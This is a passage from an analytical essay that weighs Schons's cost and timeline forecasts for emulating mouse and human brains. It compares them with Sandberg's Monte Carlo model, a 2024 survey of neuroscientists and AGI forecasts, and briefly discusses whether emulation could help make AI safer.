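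If "tens of billions" means $20–50 billion, the cost per neuron has to fall 25- to 60-fold between the two projects. That would take nine to twelve years if costs halved every two years. If the mouse emulation came in 2035, the human one would follow between 2044 and 2047. If the mouse emulation came a couple of years later, the human one would come in the late 2040s. In the guide, Schons says that a fall of three orders of magnitude would take about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law. This is consistent with the shorter wait, because a fall that large would bring a human emulation down to the price of a mouse emulation, and he accepts a much higher price.

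Neuron count may be the wrong basis for scaling, though, because imaging and storage costs depend on volume. A human brain has roughly 2,400 to 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, and scaling by volume instead adds two or three years.

The assumption about halving matters more. The cost of a reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 for the larval zebrafish in 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace, the 25- to 60-fold fall would take 25 to 31 years and push the human date into the 2060s. Progress has been faster since the 2010s, and the report's summary projects $1 per neuron by 2030. A human date in the late 2040s therefore depends on the recent pace continuing for another 20 years.

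The essay also puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than its price for the entire emulation. The connectome figure is higher because it assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure assumes those of the 2040s. Schons gets the $100 billion by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, but this works only with his lowest estimate for the mouse, $100 million. The guide's $200–300 million would give $200–300 billion. At 10 cents per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 billion, well within the emulation budget.

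The price per neuron leaves out some obstacles. A human brain expanded 24-fold in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes, and the images would take up around a billion terabytes. Researchers also can't genetically engineer living people so that their neurons glow or carry barcodes. Schons expects researchers would need to train structure-to-function models on primates or lab-grown human tissue, then hope the models transfer to the human brain.

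### Computing

Schons estimates that, with the simplest neurons, a mouse model would need about 20 GPUs (the chips used for AI) and a human model about 20,000. Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic because most of the chips' running time goes to moving data.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran into this limit in 2024, when it simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time, taking ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of its leader, Jianfeng Feng, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, well below the real number. The model's predicted brain scans correlated moderately with Feng's own. The run is good evidence that computers can handle this many neurons, but it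 provides very little evidence about whether anyone can make them behave like a brain.

Simulating neurons in more detail would cost much more. Schons says that splitting a neuron into compartments can easily multiply its parameters by 100. If hardware needs grew in proportion, the human model would require around two million of today's GPUs. That may be affordable by the late 2040s, but the cost wouldn't be negligible.

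### The error bars

With Schons's tenfold margin on cost, emulating a human brain would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to the Apollo programme, which he puts at about $300 billion in today's money. His conservative range for the human date is the late 2060s to the late 2090s. Extrapolating the historical fall in connectome costs gives a date close to the start of that range.

These margins allow for slow progress, but they may not be enough if structure-to-function prediction fails. A mouse emulation would then have to wait for whole-brain recording, which the trends above put between about 2050 and the 2060s. Most of that range is later than the mid-2050s, the guide's latest date for the mouse. The same trends give dates from the 2070s to the 2110s for a human brain, and Schons thinks recording one in full may take centuries or prove impossible.

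## How the estimates compare with other forecasts and with AGI timelines

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology trends continued and there was enough investment. Eighteen years later, Schons gives almost the same date, the late 2040s, with similar conditions. It counts a little in the forecast's favour that the date hasn't slipped, but Schons's estimate isn't independent confirmation, because his work updates the 2008 roadmap and he thanks Sandberg in his essay.

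Other forecasts have proved too optimistic. At a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, Henry Markram, who was simulating pieces of rodent brain in Switzerland, said that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union later backed the Human Brain Project, which Markram proposed and at first led. It ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing a simulated human brain. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers, calls the billion-dollar project "credibility-damaging".

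Schons's dates assume generous funding, and Markram's case shows that funding isn't enough. Markram wanted to build the model early and fill the gaps in the data by inference. Schons wants to collect complete data first, at least for a small brain, which is an improvement. But his plans for the mouse and human brains also depend on inferring activity that nobody has recorded.

At the Foresight meeting, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's cost estimate for a first human connectome is a thousand times higher.

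### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single date with a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, and Sandberg ran this one 100,000 times. Each run picks a level of biological detail and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then extrapolates the price of computing to find when that budget would be enough. It also assumes that serious work on brain scanning starts at some point within 30 years and succeeds about a decade later, give or take a decade. A third date, for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, has a much wider spread. The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

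T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In version 1.2 of the model, the median date is 2064. A quarter of successful runs finish by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, while 2.4 percent finish before 2040. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s therefore falls in the earliest quarter of those runs, which is reasonable for a date he calls optimistic.

These figures leave out the 20 percent of runs in which computers never become powerful enough. Counting those runs as failures would move the median to the early 2070s. The model also assumes that brains can be emulated, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate that probability.

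Hardware was the last obstacle in 56 percent of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Schons disagrees. The *Press & Media* page of his consultancy, MxSchons, lists as a key finding that data is the bottleneck, "not hardware or algorithms". Part of the difference comes from the budgets, since Schons allows tens of billions of dollars and Sandberg's computing budget stops at one billion. Sandberg's result also depends heavily on the computer prices used. With an older set of prices, neuroscience became the last obstacle in 51 percent of runs and the median date moved to 2059.

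The economist Robin Hanson responded to that earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He objected that the model has the cost of computing fall to near a permanent floor by about 2040. He found it "crazy implausible" that computing would stop getting cheaper so soon and remain far more expensive than biology.

If Schons and Hanson are right about hardware, the model's dates should move earlier, because the runs delayed by hardware tended to give the latest dates. That would support Schons's forecast only slightly, because the neuroscience dates are Sandberg's guesses, and he calls the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate. The model also has no separate term for recording living brains, the weakest part of Schons's own plan.

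### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). They asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers beside Schons's dates.

| Brain | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident | Schons, optimistic | Schons, conservative |
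|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | none (fly or fish: 2029–2034) | none |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 | 2030s | 2040s (essay); mid-2040s to mid-2050s (guide) |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s |

Even Schons's conservative range for a human brain ends before the survey's median date. His optimistic date is more than 25 years before the year by which the typical respondent gave human brain emulation a 10 percent chance. Schons also expects a fly or fish emulation by 2035 if someone pays for it, while the typical respondent gave even a worm emulation only a 10 percent chance by then.

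Most of the disagreement is about how long it would take to get from a mouse emulation to a human one. The survey's median dates for the two are 60 years apart, while Schons's optimistic dates are 10 to 20 years apart. Adding the survey's 60 years to his mid-2030s date for the mouse would put a human emulation at about 2095, near the end of his conservative range.

Differences in the questions explain some of the 75-year gap, but they don't obviously account for all of it. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". That means copying a particular animal or person, whereas Schons forecasts only a generic brain. Schons also assumes there will be no lack of funding and no early failures, while respondents had to allow for both. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years with no option between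 2095 and 2125, so the median of 2125 could stand for any year from about 2110 to the late 2130s.

The response rates were low, at 12.1 percent among memory researchers and 7.3 percent among people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which may have kept enthusiasts for emulation from replying at a higher rate than others. A bigger weakness is that few respondents have probably studied the costs and trends as closely as Schons has. But he spent a year talking mainly to people who work on this technology, who may be more hopeful than their colleagues.

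Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked neuroscientists whether a complete structural map of one animal's brain, plus recordings from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced that animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from the same animal. Schons's substitute for whole-brain recording in larger brains is close to the first case, although a generic emulation wouldn't need to reproduce one animal's memories.

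### When forecasters expect AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. They have an interest in predicting it soon, since they are raising money to build it. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

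A more recent forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), uses a narrower milestone, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. In August 2026 the three forecasters reported that their timelines had shortened slightly and that they were somewhat more confident in them. An Automated Coder could fall well short of AGI and wouldn't necessarily be good at running a laboratory.

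A human brain emulation would come before AGI only if AGI arrived nearly two decades later than the executives predicted, or if the emulation arrived earlier than even Schons's optimistic date. Only his first step, emulating a fly or fish brain, falls in the same period as the early AGI forecasts.

### Would AI speed up emulation?

Schons doesn't think AI progress makes his dates too conservative. He expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. The work also requires expensive equipment, lab skills that take years to learn, and ethical approval for research on human brains.

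The record so far mostly supports him.

| Step | What AI has changed | What still sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading neurons | large gains in tests, smaller ones in practice | people correcting the software's errors |
| Preparing and imaging tissue | little | chemical processing, number of microscopes |
| Recording living brains | little | how deep light reaches, how long animals can be recorded |
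| Predicting activity from structure | provides the method | too few blocks of brain both recorded and mapped |
| Fitting models | faster and more automatic | shortage of data to fit |

AI has helped most with mapping the brain's wiring. This adds to what *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post from January 2026, calls a "widening gap" between researchers' ability to map large brains and their ability to record activity in them. Even for wiring, new tools take time to reach working projects. In September 2026, 16 months after Google released its PATHFINDER tool, the zebrafish team still needed years of human proofreading.

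The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't easily apply to brain emulation. One measure Lifland and colleagues use is "coding uplift", or how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. A programmer can test an idea in minutes, but ten hours of recordings from a mouse take ten hours to make. Faster coding should help with simulation software and image analysis, but Schons regards those as lesser obstacles.

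His argument is weaker over a longer period. Suppose AI can speed up a share p of the work by a factor s. The schedule then shrinks to this fraction of its original length:

(1 − p) + p/s

Schons's estimate of the late 2040s for a human emulation is about 22 years from 2026. If AI made half of that work ten times faster than he already assumes, the whole would take about 12 years and finish around 2038. To finish by 2031, AI would have to eliminate more than three quarters of the schedule. So Schons is right that a few slow steps limit the total gain. His dates already assume that software will take over most proofreading, but faster progress on other steps could still bring them forward by years. Money can also shorten some of the slow steps. For example, twice as many microscopes can image a brain in half the time, and an economy transformed by AI could probably afford them.

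Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews predictions that neuroscientists published in 2014 and concludes that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". He also finds that researchers who set out to build new tools were often right about which capability would be valuable but wrong about how to get it. Schons's roadmap could be wrong in the same way if recording or structure-to-function prediction improves by a route that nobody has proposed yet.

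AGI would change the schedule more than today's AI does. If it arrived tomorrow and did all the analysis and design almost instantly, researchers would still have to grow neurons in the laboratory to learn how they change with experience. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. Two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them, would take three to six months. Scanning a mouse brain and testing the emulation might take two to four months, and scanning a human brain another two to four.

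Those rough figures add up to 7 to 14 months. They assume that every step works almost at once and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment to run the scanning in parallel, so about a year is the minimum and several years seems more likely. Even so, if AGI came in the early 2030s and people wanted emulations badly enough, a human emulation could arrive well before the late 2040s. Schons's date for it makes most sense if AGI comes late or does little to help laboratory science.

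### A brain that cannot learn?

Critics of the forecast say it describes a brain that processes signals but never changes its connections. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory or learn a new skill.

This misdescribes Schons's target. He says any viable emulation must include neuroplasticity, the changes in wiring that result from activity. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* likewise defines emulation models as reproducing "how connections change over time".

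The criticism is much stronger against the budget and the schedule. Schons's insect budget includes no cost for plasticity, and the weaker minimal standard doesn't require plasticity. The plan also doesn't explain how anyone would collect the data. Synapses change strength over minutes and hours, and neurons grow and prune connections over days and weeks. Researchers would want to examine the same synapses repeatedly to learn the rules behind these changes, but the methods that show a whole brain's synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue.

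Small errors in these rules could also matter a great deal. Drugs and lack of sleep can impair memory while leaving a person able to walk and talk, so an emulation might pass a short behavioural test and still learn abnormally. Schons is forecasting emulations that learn normally for a month. His dates would be easier to believe if he were forecasting only a few minutes of normal behaviour, which is what most of his evidence concerns.

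### The hope that emulation could make AI safer

Schons writes that his motives for working on brain emulation were at first "primarily centered around constraining risks and harms from advanced AI". He thought that transferring human thought and behaviour directly into AI models might make them act more in line with human values. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

Researchers at the 2023 workshop also discussed whether faster work on emulation could produce software minds that shared human values because they came from human brains. Foresight Institute lists three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and speeding it up must not create new dangers.

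Schons's dates make the first two conditions hard to meet. Even his best case puts a human emulation nearly two decades after the AGI date company leaders have predicted. By then people would already have made the most important decisions about how to build and control advanced AI. More funding could bring emulation forward, but closing that gap would mean cutting most of the schedule, including the steps that are hardest to speed up.

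The first emulations would also be poorly suited to the job. The generic emulation that Schons forecasts wouldn't be a copy of anyone, so it couldn't fulfill one version of the hope, which is to have copies of trusted people supervise AI systems. It would also be expensive to run. At $2 an hour per GPU, the 20,000 GPUs he estimates for the simplest human model would cost $40,000 an hour. Cheaper hardware will lower that cost by the 2040s, but AI will also become cheaper to run.

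The third condition may fail too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished human emulation would be very helpful but that partial progress toward one would be dangerous. Researchers who had solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problem could use what they had learned about the brain to build more capable AI. The argument depends on AI developers still having much to learn from neuroscience, and recent AI progress has owed little to it. If that continues, the danger is small, but half-finished emulation research is also unlikely to help make AI safe.

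The hope is most plausible if governments halt or greatly slow AI development long enough for emulation to catch up. On Schons's optimistic dates, a pause beginning now would have to last about 20 years. A pause that began after AI became good at laboratory science could be much shorter, because researchers could use that AI to speed up emulation research.

Schons now argues for emulation mainly as a scientific tool, for example to try some experiments on a digital brain before repeating them in a living one. This argument doesn't depend on emulation arriving before AGI, and emulating a fly or fish brain would be enough to start testing it.
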